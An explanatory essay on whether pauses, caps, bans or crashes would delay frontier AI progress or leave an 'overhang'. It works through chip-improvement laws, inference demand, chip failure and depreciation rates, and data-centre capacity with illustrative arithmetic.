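# Overhang and catch-up after interruptions to AI progress

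## What an interruption stops and what carries on

An interruption to AI progress is any event that temporarily halts or slows the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. Companies or governments may choose to interrupt progress through a pause, a ban or a cap on the computing power that developers may use. A financial crash may also force an interruption on everyone. The lasting delay is hard to estimate because some of what drives AI progress stops during an interruption and some of it carries on.

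Suppose all frontier training stops at the start of 2027 and resumes at the start of 2029, and some capability would otherwise have arrived at the start of 2030. It may now arrive two years late, at the start of 2032. Or it may arrive only a few months late, in the spring of 2030, because engineers kept improving chips, companies kept installing them in data centres and researchers kept having ideas while frontier training was stopped. People who want a pause to do safety research or write laws need the delay to last. Critics of pauses expect developers to rush to make up the lost time, and some think this would be more dangerous than steady progress.

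### Training, inference and compute

Developers train a model by passing text and other data through a large network of adjustable numbers and correcting the numbers, step by step, until the output improves. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Both need specialised chips, which a company has to divide among competing uses. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) lists three: serving customers, research that makes models more capable (training runs and experiments to find better methods), and research that makes models safer.

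In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 arithmetic operations would have needed around half of them (at least 200,000, and probably more) for three months. Josh You thought this "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI needed the chips for its customers and experiments. By one estimate, inference alone took 44% of its computing power.

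Installed compute means all the AI chips in working order at a given date, whatever they are used for. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Frontier developers don't hold most of this compute, so a halt to frontier training directly affects only some of the world's AI chips.

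A count of chips also leaves out algorithmic progress, as researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical computation by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches last year's results with a third of the operations, a developer with last year's chips has three times last year's effective compute.

### Two meanings of "overhang"

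The backlog that an interruption leaves behind is usually called an "overhang", a term that first meant something else. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a computing overhang in 2012, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) explain the idea in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. If computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove very hard to find, a great deal of cheap hardware will already exist when somebody finds them. Copies of the first human-like AI could then spread across that hardware and soon outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* gives the same definition and adds the opposite case, in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is expensive to run and stays rare.

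Nick Bostrom used the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, says that more hardware progress means a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and so a faster explosion in its abilities. In the comments to *Superintelligence 6*, a participant in the same group objected that cheap, useful hardware that could partly substitute for good software was unlikely to go unused until the last moment. Later events fit this objection fairly well. Developers did use more hardware as soon as it was worthwhile, and according to Transformer, they had run out of chips in 2025.

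Today "overhang" mostly refers to training. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman says that an overhang exists to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, above all by scaling up training. Overhang in this sense is measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. Developers need permission to use the hardware, whereas in the older sense they needed an invention. Some uses are looser. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) applies the word to everything that was ready before ChatGPT, from the close to 100 million graphics chips made each year to the vast stock of digital text.

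The older and newer senses of "overhang" are easy to mix up, since both describe unused hardware and a sudden jump, and both have been used to argue against going slowly. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the older argument, which they think is a bad one. The argument is that if the smartest AIs always need nearly all the world's hardware to run, no single breakthrough can release thousands of them at once, so it is safer to push ahead and keep the hardware in use. The newer argument is that a pause lets unused training capacity build up, which developers then use all at once.

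But the two senses require different evidence. The older depends on how many copies of a finished system the world's chips could run, and the newer on how large a single training run one developer could mount within months. Twenty million H100s could run a great many copies of a system, but that doesn't mean anybody could soon train one model on a large share of them. The two kinds of overhang can also occur together. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's post guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. If so, the training cluster alone could have run more than a thousand copies (10,000 / 8 = 1,250). A developer that trained a much larger model after a pause would have the hardware to run many copies of it on the same day. From here on, "overhang" is used in the newer sense, for the gap between what developers are doing and what they could quickly do with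 the inputs at hand.

### A rejoined curve or a stopped clock

Whether an overhang leads to faster progress depends on what happens when training resumes, and Stein-Perlman offers two deliberately simple models of this. In one, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the pause, and developers catch up to it afterwards. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from the point where it stopped.

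The two models give different values for the residual delay, which is how much later a capability arrives than it would have without the interruption. Suppose a pause lasts for time *t*, and a capability was due at time *d* after the pause began.

- With the stopped clock, the capability arrives at *d* + *t*. The residual delay is *t*, whatever *d* is.
- With the rejoined curve, and an instant return to it, a capability due after the pause arrives at *d*, and the residual delay is zero. A capability due during the pause arrives on the day the pause ends, and the residual delay is *t* − *d*.

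Even complete catch-up delays any capability due during the pause. If training stopped from 2027 to 2029, a capability due at the start of 2028 would arrive one year late under the curve model, in which progress rejoins its earlier path, and two years late under the clock model, in which progress resumes where it stopped. A capability due in 2030 would arrive on time under the curve model and two years late under the clock model. The choice of model also matters to a single company. If the clock model is right, a leader that pauses alone loses a month of its lead for every month it pauses, while under the curve model it can regain the lead.

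Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but says he doesn't know where. One of his test questions is how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of computation. If the answer is "much weaker", a developer can't make much progress with computation alone, and the effect of a pause depends on where the other gains came from. A pause might not delay them much if they came from ideas that spread through the field over the years, but it would if they came from the practice of building each model in between.

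He thinks a training run of 10^28 operations should go better for a developer that did one of 10^27 the year before, though he can't say by how much. Progress in AI also leads to further progress, because better models speed up research, bring in revenue and investment, attract staff and produce useful data. A pause in the growth of training runs weakens all of these effects, which makes full catch-up less likely than the curve model alone implies. Alarming new capabilities can also slow progress by provoking regulation or restraint, but he judges that on balance the feedback loops speed it up.

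A burst of progress requires both the ability to catch up and a restriction that ends suddenly or that developers manage to evade. If a cap holds and nobody can get around it, developers can't use their ability to catch up, and if a government raises the cap gradually, there is no sudden jump. A developer can also choose not to use its overhang to go faster. In Gan's model, compute quadruples every year, so a lab that starts a year late can keep to its original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Every milestone then comes exactly one year late, even though the lab has an overhang.

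### Which inputs keep growing

Stein-Perlman calls the claim that slowing AI creates an overhang "far too strong", because some ways of slowing it, such as making compute more expensive, plainly don't. The table shows the expected effect of five kinds of interruption on five inputs to AI progress, based on how each interruption works and before looking at evidence.

| Interruption | Chip improvement | Chip stock | Algorithms | People | Capital |
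|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | Continues | Grows | Continue, on runs below the cap | Mostly stay | Continues, with less reason to build the largest clusters |
| Halt to all training | Continues while inference pays for new chips | Grows, for inference | Slow sharply; work on running existing models goes on | Some leave | Depends on revenue from existing models |
| Ban on research | Continues while inference pays for new chips | Grows, for inference | Stop where the ban holds | Move to other fields | Leaves research, may stay in products |
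| Limit on chip production | Slows or stops for the restricted chips | Levels off, then shrinks as chips fail | Continue on existing chips | Mostly stay | Moves to whatever the limit permits |
| Financial crash | Slows as orders fall | Existing chips remain, few new ones arrive | Continue with less compute | Layoffs | Shrinks |

A cap on training runs lets nearly everything else keep growing, which is why it is the standard example of a policy that might produce an overhang. A halt to all training would stop more, but data centres would still run existing models. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that developers could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and the public could go on using ChatGPT or Claude as before. The revenue from that use would still pay for chips.

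Some proposals target chips for this reason. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposes a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train models and make only chips that run approved ones. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived, so the stock available for a renewed race would shrink during the pause.

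No authority can end a crash, unlike these other interruptions. Funding returns when investors choose to invest again, and until then the effect may be a long slowdown that doesn't end at any one moment. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models slower growth in compute, though not a crash. It assumes that the length of software task an AI can complete half the time, measured in human working time, grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. With OpenAI's spending forecasts as input, the model projects that AI will reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The paper presents the scenario as mainly illustrative, and the four-year gap is more interesting than either date.

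The table leaves out delays in releasing finished models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on inputs, such as compute or the use of AI in AI research, from rules that require companies to test models for longer before release. During a release delay, developers keep training, and capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before.

A real interruption may not fit any single row. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks) for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. According to 80,000 Hours, that hold lasted a few weeks. The interruption was too short and too partial to show whether progress returned to its earlier trend or stayed behind it by the length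 of the pause.

### Two years of frozen spending

Some arithmetic shows how large the backlog could become. Epoch AI's median estimates are that the computation a dollar of hardware buys (price-performance) rises 1.35 times a year, and that algorithmic efficiency rises 3 times a year. Let a developer's spending stay frozen for two years while both trends continue. At the end, each dollar buys

(1.35 × 3)² ≈ 16

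times as much effective compute as at the start. Hardware contributes a factor of about 1.8 and algorithms a factor of 9. A developer that kept its old chips and bought no new ones would have the 9 without the 1.8.

The estimate of 16 is uncertain. With both trends at the low ends of Epoch's intervals (1.25 and 2), the result is about 6, and with both at the high ends (1.47 and 6), it is about 78, though both are unlikely to be at the same extreme. A more recent Epoch AI estimate, based on chips bought from 2023 to 2025, puts growth in price-performance at about 49% a year, which would raise the 16 to 20. In the same data, price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market, so the hardware gain during a pause depends a good deal on which two years the pause covers.

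The residual delay implied by the factor of 16 also depends on how spending would have grown without the pause. Suppose, for illustration, that budgets would have doubled each year. Effective compute would then have grown about 8.1 times a year, or 66 times over the two years. A developer that restarts with its old budget has 16 times its original effective compute, which it would have reached after 16 months without the pause. It is therefore eight months behind. If investors quadrupled its budget on the first day, there would be no delay. This calculation assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, and it ignores lost practice and the time it takes to put new chips to work.

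It also assumes that the pause leaves both trends unchanged, and most of the disagreement about catch-up concerns that assumption. Epoch measured the trends in years when frontier training was growing. The factor of 9 holds only if researchers find better algorithms just as fast without large runs to learn from. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, they would find them more slowly, and capability growth slows in step with the compute available for training and experiments. The factor of 1.8 looks safer, but it also depends on chip makers continuing to design and sell new generations after their most demanding customers have stopped training.

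## Whether chips keep improving when frontier training is halted

Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.8 to the two-year backlog, or 2.2 on Epoch AI's newer estimate. How much of that gain would arrive during a pause depends on why chips improve. If they improve mainly with time, as the semiconductor industry continues its research, a pause changes little. A commenter at AI Impacts took this view, writing that compute "will keep getting cheaper regardless of whether we pause frontier AI". But if chips improve because companies make and sell so many of them, a pause that cuts sales will also slow the improvement.

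### Moore's law and Wright's law

Economists have a formula for each view. Moore's law began as an observation about the number of transistors on a chip, but in its general form it holds that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

C(t) = C₀ × e^(−mt)

Here C₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and m is the rate of decline. Wright's law, which goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, ignores the calendar and makes cost depend on Z, the total number of units ever produced:

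C(Z) = C₁ × Z^(−w)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

A slump in production slows the fall in cost under Wright's law but not under Moore's law. Suppose a factory has made a million units, and its cost per unit falls 20% with each doubling of total output (w ≈ 0.32). If it makes another million this year, the total doubles and the cost falls by 20%. If it makes only 250,000, the total grows by a quarter and the cost falls by about 7% (1.25^(−0.32) ≈ 0.93). If it makes none, the cost doesn't fall. Under Moore's law with a decline of 20% a year, the cost falls by 20% in all three cases.

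Both laws fit the past well, which makes it hard to choose between them. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested them in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and output data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted the formulas to the data up to each past year and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The gap between the two was about a tenth of the variation between technologies.

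*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test on 51 products, in which Wright's law was again only slightly ahead. The test gave Wright's law some advantage, because its forecasts used the true figures for later output, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

The laws perform alike because output in nearly all these industries grew exponentially. If total output grows at a steady rate r and cost follows Wright's law, then cost falls at the steady rate m = w × r, which is Moore's law. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, for example, the cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year while total output grew by about 79% a year. This can be described as a fall of 39% a year or of 44% per doubling of output, and these figures alone give no reason to prefer either description. For DRAM, the standard type of computer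 memory, the fall per doubling was about 38%. Both falls per doubling are much steeper than the 20% in the example above.

The two laws would give different forecasts for a pause that cut chip sales, but the data include few similar cases. Nagy and colleagues note that annual output rarely fell much in their sample. They also tried a formula that combines the two laws, which would be the natural one to use for a pause. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. They took this as a sign of how hard it is to separate learning from other sources of change.

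Other researchers have reached firmer but different conclusions. Lafond and colleagues report that Alberth (2008) found Wright's law far better than a time trend, while Funk and Magee (2015) found that technologies can improve substantially before anyone has much experience producing them.

### American production in the Second World War

The best evidence on falling output comes from American military production between 1940 and 1945, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*. Military needs determined demand, so lower prices did not cause the armed forces to order more weapons. Output also rose steeply and then levelled off or fell, which let the researchers try to separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time.

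They used data on monthly labour hours per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles; unit costs for more than 500 products; and price indices for military contracts. Time accounted for 33% of the fall in labour hours, 60% of the fall in unit costs and 54% of the fall in contract prices. They concluded that experience and time mattered about equally. After they allowed for both, the amount produced in a given month had almost no effect on costs, so a fall in output did not by itself raise them.

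One of the cases studied by Lafond and colleagues looks a lot like a pause in orders. Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car continued to fall. Under Wright's law they should, since a slower factory still adds to its total output. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, by Mishina (1999), found instead that productivity stopped growing when Boeing scaled production down. Lafond and colleagues say that this result doesn't generalise to their data, but they also found that the effect of experience varied a great deal between products.

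The comparison with AI chips is loose. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas chip companies replace their designs every year or two. The effect these estimates attribute to time also includes any effect of rapidly growing military research, because the study had no monthly data to measure research separately. If a pause led chip companies to cut research, the progress attributed to time would slow too. An even split is therefore only a reasonable middle case for chips.

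### The recent record of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grows 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), a figure it still gave in *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026. Nearly all of the gain came from new designs. In Epoch AI's data, the price of an H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, while Nvidia sold enormous numbers of them. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that began selling in volume in 2025, offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 did that year. If chip companies kept making today's designs during a pause but introduced no new ones, buyers would see little improvement.

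These figures also measure prices, which include the seller's profit. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so on average a product that sells for $4 costs about $1 to make. If weak demand forced the margin down to 50%, the same product would sell for $2, and price-performance would double without any technical progress. At Epoch's trend rate, that doubling would take 1.7 years. A fall in demand could therefore make chips cheaper at first, even if it slowed the work on better ones.

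Epoch also estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Together with the 49%, this gives a rough version of Wright's law for AI chips. If sales had always grown at that rate, w would be ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.44, and the cost of computation would fall by about 26% with each doubling of the total ever sold. The calculation only restates the two trends, so it doesn't show that sales cause the improvement. We can still use it to compare what two years of weaker sales would do under each law.

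The table gives the improvement in performance per dollar over two years. The middle column splits the improvement equally between time and experience, as in the wartime study. All the numbers are illustrative calculations.

| Chip sales over the two years | Time only (Moore) | Half and half | Experience only (Wright) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5 times a year | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Halve at once, then grow 2.5 times a year | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
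| Stay at the level of the year before | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Run at half the level of the year before | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Stop | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Even under a pure Wright's law, sales have to fall a long way before chips stop improving. With the ninefold gain from algorithms in the earlier calculation, the backlog after two years is a factor of 20 if chips improve with time alone, and about 11 if they improve only with production experience and sales run at half their old level. The backlog is large in both cases, and algorithms account for most of it.

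### Demand from training and demand from inference

Which row of the table applies depends on how much demand for chips would remain after a halt. Nearly all of Nvidia's revenue now comes from AI. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion out of $57.0 billion, or 90%. A year later, the share was about 93%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Everything else Nvidia sells, including graphics cards for games, brought in about $8 billion.

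Nvidia doesn't divide these sales into training and inference. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in November 2025 that demand for both was growing exponentially. Inference took an estimated 44% of OpenAI's computing power. Many of Nvidia's other customers don't train frontier models at all, so frontier training probably uses a smaller share of Nvidia's chips than training does of OpenAI's computing power.

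If training accounted for half of all chip sales and a halt removed that half overnight, inference sales growing 2.5-fold a year would make up the loss in about nine months. The second row of the table describes this case, in which most of the improvement remains even under pure Wright's law. But inference sales might not keep growing that fast. Companies buy chips for inference partly because they expect new models to attract new customers, and it is hard to know how long demand would grow if the models stayed the same.

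If inference were the only large market left, chip designers would also have more reason to optimise for it. A developer that resumed training might then find that the new chips had improved less for training than for inference. Nvidia already advertises Blackwell's results on an inference benchmark, with ten times the output per megawatt of the previous generation.

### The argument that a pause would starve chip progress

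*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post drafted in August 2023, argues that a pause would badly slow hardware progress. Demand would fall for nearly everything that goes into frontier AI, so chip companies would spend less on research, invest less in new factories and make fewer chips. Many steps also have to happen in sequence, so developers might need almost as long to work through the backlog after a pause as they would have needed without one. The post cites the 2023 chip shortage as strong evidence. If manufacturers were too cautious to build enough capacity during a boom, they would presumably be even more cautious when their largest customers stopped buying.

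Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that Nvidia also sold graphics cards for games and that demand for inference would continue to grow. Gaming sales are now too small to replace much of the AI business, so this argument depends almost entirely on demand for inference. The same reader offered two other explanations for the shortage: there are physical limits to how fast anyone can build factories, and a company with little competition makes more money by producing less. A second reader thought that existing commitments would delay cuts in research by a few years. A third argued that the supply chain and a limited pool of expertise determine the pace of hardware progress more than demand does.

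The chip shortage seems to support the critics. Huang said in November 2025 that chips for cloud computing were sold out. When demand exceeds what factories can make, other buyers would take many of the chips that frontier developers no longer wanted, and production would fall only once demand dropped below what the factories could supply.

Nvidia could also afford to continue its research through a severe slump. In the quarter to July 2026, it had revenue of $96.2 billion and operating expenses, which include research, of $8.2 billion. If revenue fell to $35 billion, its level in the quarter to October 2024, a gross margin of 75% would leave about $26 billion, around three times those expenses, and a margin of 50% would leave about twice those expenses.

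A company that can afford research may not want to fund it, though. Nvidia's operating expenses rose 54% in the year its revenue doubled, so its spending does respond to demand, if less than proportionally. In the comments, the post's writer asked whether Nvidia's plans could really be independent of its expected sales, which seems unlikely. Nvidia also relies on other companies to make its chips and memory, and those companies have to pay for factories before they know how much they will sell.

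Some predictions on the critics' side are far too high. One reader estimated that a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause, by assuming three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last. At Epoch's rate of 49% a year, it would buy about 3.3 times as much. The reader multiplied the 64 by similar guesses for algorithms and spending to get 32,000, so the hardware error alone inflates the total about twentyfold.

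### How the type of pause changes the answer

The reply to the demand argument is most convincing for a cap on the size of training runs, because most uses of chips would continue. One reader of the forum post thought such a cap would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. The figure is a guess, but the reasoning holds for hardware as long as the cap doesn't discourage investors from funding inference.

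A halt to all training removes more demand, and the effect depends on how long it lasts. Nvidia has committed to buying $390 billion worth of supplies and capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that $69 billion of this falls due by late January 2027 and another $203 billion in the following financial year. These contracts would keep Nvidia's suppliers paid through a pause of a year or so, even if Nvidia had more parts than it could sell. But about 70% of the commitments would run out by early 2028. After that, suppliers would depend on new orders, which Nvidia would base on the sales it then expected. In a pause of five or ten years, the demand argument becomes much stronger unless inference has grown enough to replace the lost demand.

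The demand argument is also strong for a financial crash, because a crash can cut spending on both training and inference. The lower rows of the table are more plausible in that case, and chip companies would have less money for research and less reason to do it.

Unlike a training pause, a limit on chip production restricts supply whatever the demand. Under Wright's law, it directly slows the fall in costs. Under Moore's law, engineers could keep improving their designs, but developers couldn't buy the improved chips in quantity until the limit ended. One of the readers who doubted that a training pause would do much preferred this kind of restriction. He argued that if a large chip factory opens five years late, its owners can't recover the lost time the way software developers can.

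## What happens to existing chips and data centres during an interruption

A developer that resumes training after an interruption starts with the chips that still work, both its own and any it can buy or rent. How many there are depends on how fast old chips go out of use and on whether anyone has kept buying new ones. Estimates of a chip's life run from one year to more than eight, partly because people use the word "life" for three different processes:

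- Physical failure: the chip breaks and nobody repairs it.
- Economic obsolescence: the chip works, but its output no longer pays for its electricity, or a newer chip would earn more from the same power supply.
- Accounting depreciation: the owner spreads the purchase price over a fixed number of years in its accounts. After that the chip is worth nothing on paper, though it may still be running.

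Only physical failure destroys computing power. Owners can switch obsolete chips back on, and changing a chip's value in the accounts doesn't change what it can do.

### How often chips break

In December 2025, SpaceDaily reported that a Meta study had found an annual failure rate of 9%. The figure probably comes from the training run for Llama 3, Meta's language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions to training in 54 days, 58.7% of them due to problems with the GPUs (graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip). On a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs, that is roughly one GPU problem a year for every ten GPUs.

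But a chip can survive a failure that interrupts a training run. *Leto* (2026) separates failures that require a reset, repair or replacement from those after which training can resume on the same hardware. At ByteDance, a restart on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs. In a study of a much smaller cluster of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. Some of the remaining failures need only a reset. The share of chips permanently lost each year is therefore probably well below 9%.

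The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, uses it to check claims about AI chips. In the best-cooled part of the machine, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, more than 90% had survived in the coolest positions within that part, and a little over 60% in the highest positions. Newer chips draw more power and may be less reliable. One production study that *Leto* cites found uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often on H100s as on the older A100s.

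Heavy use also seems to make chips fail more often. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) compared two Meta clusters with a combined 24,000 A100s. One had 6.50 failures per thousand server-days and the other 2.34, and technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often in the first. The researchers suggest that the first cluster's workloads may have taxed its chips more. If so, chips that move from training to lighter work during a pause could last longer.

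An interruption could also cut off repairs. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many of these failures needed repair by the vendor. If nobody repaired or replaced anything, a rate of 2% a month would disable 22% of the hardware in a year. Operators could take parts from broken servers to fix others, so the real loss would be smaller. A ban on making chips would do more damage if it also covered spare parts.

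Failures disrupt large training runs more than inference, because in most large runs one broken GPU stops all the others. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Their method restarts only the affected part of the cluster and raises this to 80%. Without such methods, ageing chips would become hard to use for a frontier training run well before they became useless for inference.

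### Why obsolescence depends on newer chips

Obsolescence is usually faster than wear. A formula in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), written for data centres in space but equally valid on the ground, adds the two together. If chips fail permanently at a yearly rate λ and the newest chips improve at a yearly rate g, then after t years an old stock's computing power, relative to the newest chips, is

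e^(−(λ + g)t)

Suppose, for illustration, that chips fail at a rate λ of 5% a year and new chips improve at a rate g of 30% a year. After three years, the old stock has fallen to 35% of its original standing relative to the best chips available. If better chips stop arriving, g is zero and the figure is 86%. The same number of chips still work in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the improvement in new chips.

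Five years after its 2020 launch, the A100 chip still earned far more than its electricity cost, so that cost alone was not enough reason to retire it. A server with eight A100s draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each chip uses about 8 cents of electricity an hour. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) put the rent at $1.35 an hour in December 2025, when prices were low. Cooling, space and staff add to the cost of running the chip.

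Where power is scarce, competition from newer chips shortens the working life of old ones much more, because Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times as efficient on the index that Princeton CITP cites. If a halt to chip production means nobody can get a Blackwell, owners will keep using old chips they would otherwise have replaced.

A chip can lose almost all its resale value while it still works. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the price of Nvidia's V100 from $10,000 at its launch in 2018 to $60 second-hand in March 2026. They built a cluster of 128 used V100s and ran language models on it for a year. The cluster made financial sense only where electricity was cheap, because the old chips use much more energy than newer ones for each word they produce.

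Developers stop using chips for frontier training before they stop using them for inference. Among chip designs from the V100 onwards, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a design's release and its last known use for a frontier model. This period would also lengthen during a production halt, because developers switch to new designs when those are better, and there would be no new designs to switch to.

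### The dispute over useful lives

Companies have to state in their accounts how long they expect their servers to last. In the early 2020s, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all raised the figure from three or four years to six, according to theCUBE Research. They have since diverged:

| Company | Stated life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 before | Shortened from January 2025 |
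| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Lengthened from January 2025 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | None since the move to 6 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | None since the move to 6 |

Hudson Labs quotes Amazon's filings on the change to its equipment's useful life, and *Hyperscaler AI Capex* gives the six-year figures for Alphabet and Microsoft. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) reports that Amazon said technology was developing faster. Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, according to Deep Quarry. Meta adopted a longer useful life, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to its net income.

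Critics think cloud companies depreciate their chips over too many years. The investor Michael Burry accused the largest of these companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He and Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton CITP estimated a realistic useful life of two or three years. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told reporters that chips lose 85–90% of their market value within three to four years. Kshirsagar's main evidence was that the price of renting an H100 had fallen from a peak of over $8 an hour to $2.10 by December 2025. He also doubted that there were enough buyers for the chips that frontier developers would discard.

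Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully utilised. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) said Google was also still making full use of seven- and eight-year-old chips of its own design. They argued that a larger number of old chips can stand in for new ones for inference. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave announced a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after their launch.

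The claim of "one to three years" deserves much less weight than either side's figures. Tom's Hardware took it from an unnamed Google architect whose identity it couldn't verify. Goedecke traced the quote to what was apparently a paid interview for investors. If the claim is about physical failure, the Titan data contradict it.

GPU rents rose in 2026, contrary to the critics' expectations. H100s went from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report based on the same price data that Princeton CITP used. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that every chip rented for 9–143% more than a six-year straight-line decline would imply. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, posted prices for chips from 2020–2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60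 between October 2024 and November 2026, while prices for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

The defenders have so far been right about the A100 and H100. But Nvidia, CoreWeave and Andreessen Horowitz all gain if investors believe that chips keep their value, and a shortage of computing power explains much of the rise. Opinions also change with the market. In March 2025 Jensen Huang joked that there were "not many" circumstances in which Nvidia's previous generation was fine. By October 2026 he was saying that GPUs last eight years or longer, as *Nvidia* (2026), another Russian report, describes. A crash in demand could prove the critics right about prices even if the chips still worked.

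### A shrinking stock and a growing one

Some arithmetic shows what these rates would do to the stock during an interruption. Suppose it loses 20% of its computing power every year and nobody buys replacements. After three years,

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

so about 51% remains. A loss of 20% a year is pessimistic, close to IBM's lower rate with no repairs at all. At 5% a year, 86% would remain.

Epoch AI estimates that compute capacity recently grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If 20% of the old stock was lost that year, purchases must have supplied about 69 of every 100 units in place at the end. The table starts from 100 units, keeps the loss at 20% a year and varies the purchases. Its figures are illustrative.

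| Purchases during the interruption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 64 | 51 |
| Half of last year's | 115 | 126 | 136 |
| Same as last year's | 149 | 189 | 220 |
| Enough for the stock to keep growing 2.6 times a year | 260 | 676 | 1,758 |

Even with a high loss rate, purchases would have to fall by about 70% before the stock began to shrink. If inference demand keeps chip purchases at the recent pace, the stock after three years is 34 times as large as it would be with no purchases. The policies that produce the top and bottom rows could both be called a "three-year pause".

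### Buildings, power and fibre

Goedecke estimates that chips and the servers around them account for 50–70% of spending on a data centre. The rest goes on things such as land, power and cooling, most of which last far longer. The operators of Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, use GPUs intensively for five or six years and then move them to lighter work. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) puts the lifespan of Jean Zay's power equipment at 25 years and that of its cooling system at 20. Power plants and grid connections can also serve other customers while AI companies don't need them.

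Power and data centre space may matter more than old chips to a developer that wants to restart quickly. CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power in August 2026 but only 1.5 gigawatts in operation. If construction continued during a training halt, companies like CoreWeave could connect the rest and have space ready for new chips when training resumed.

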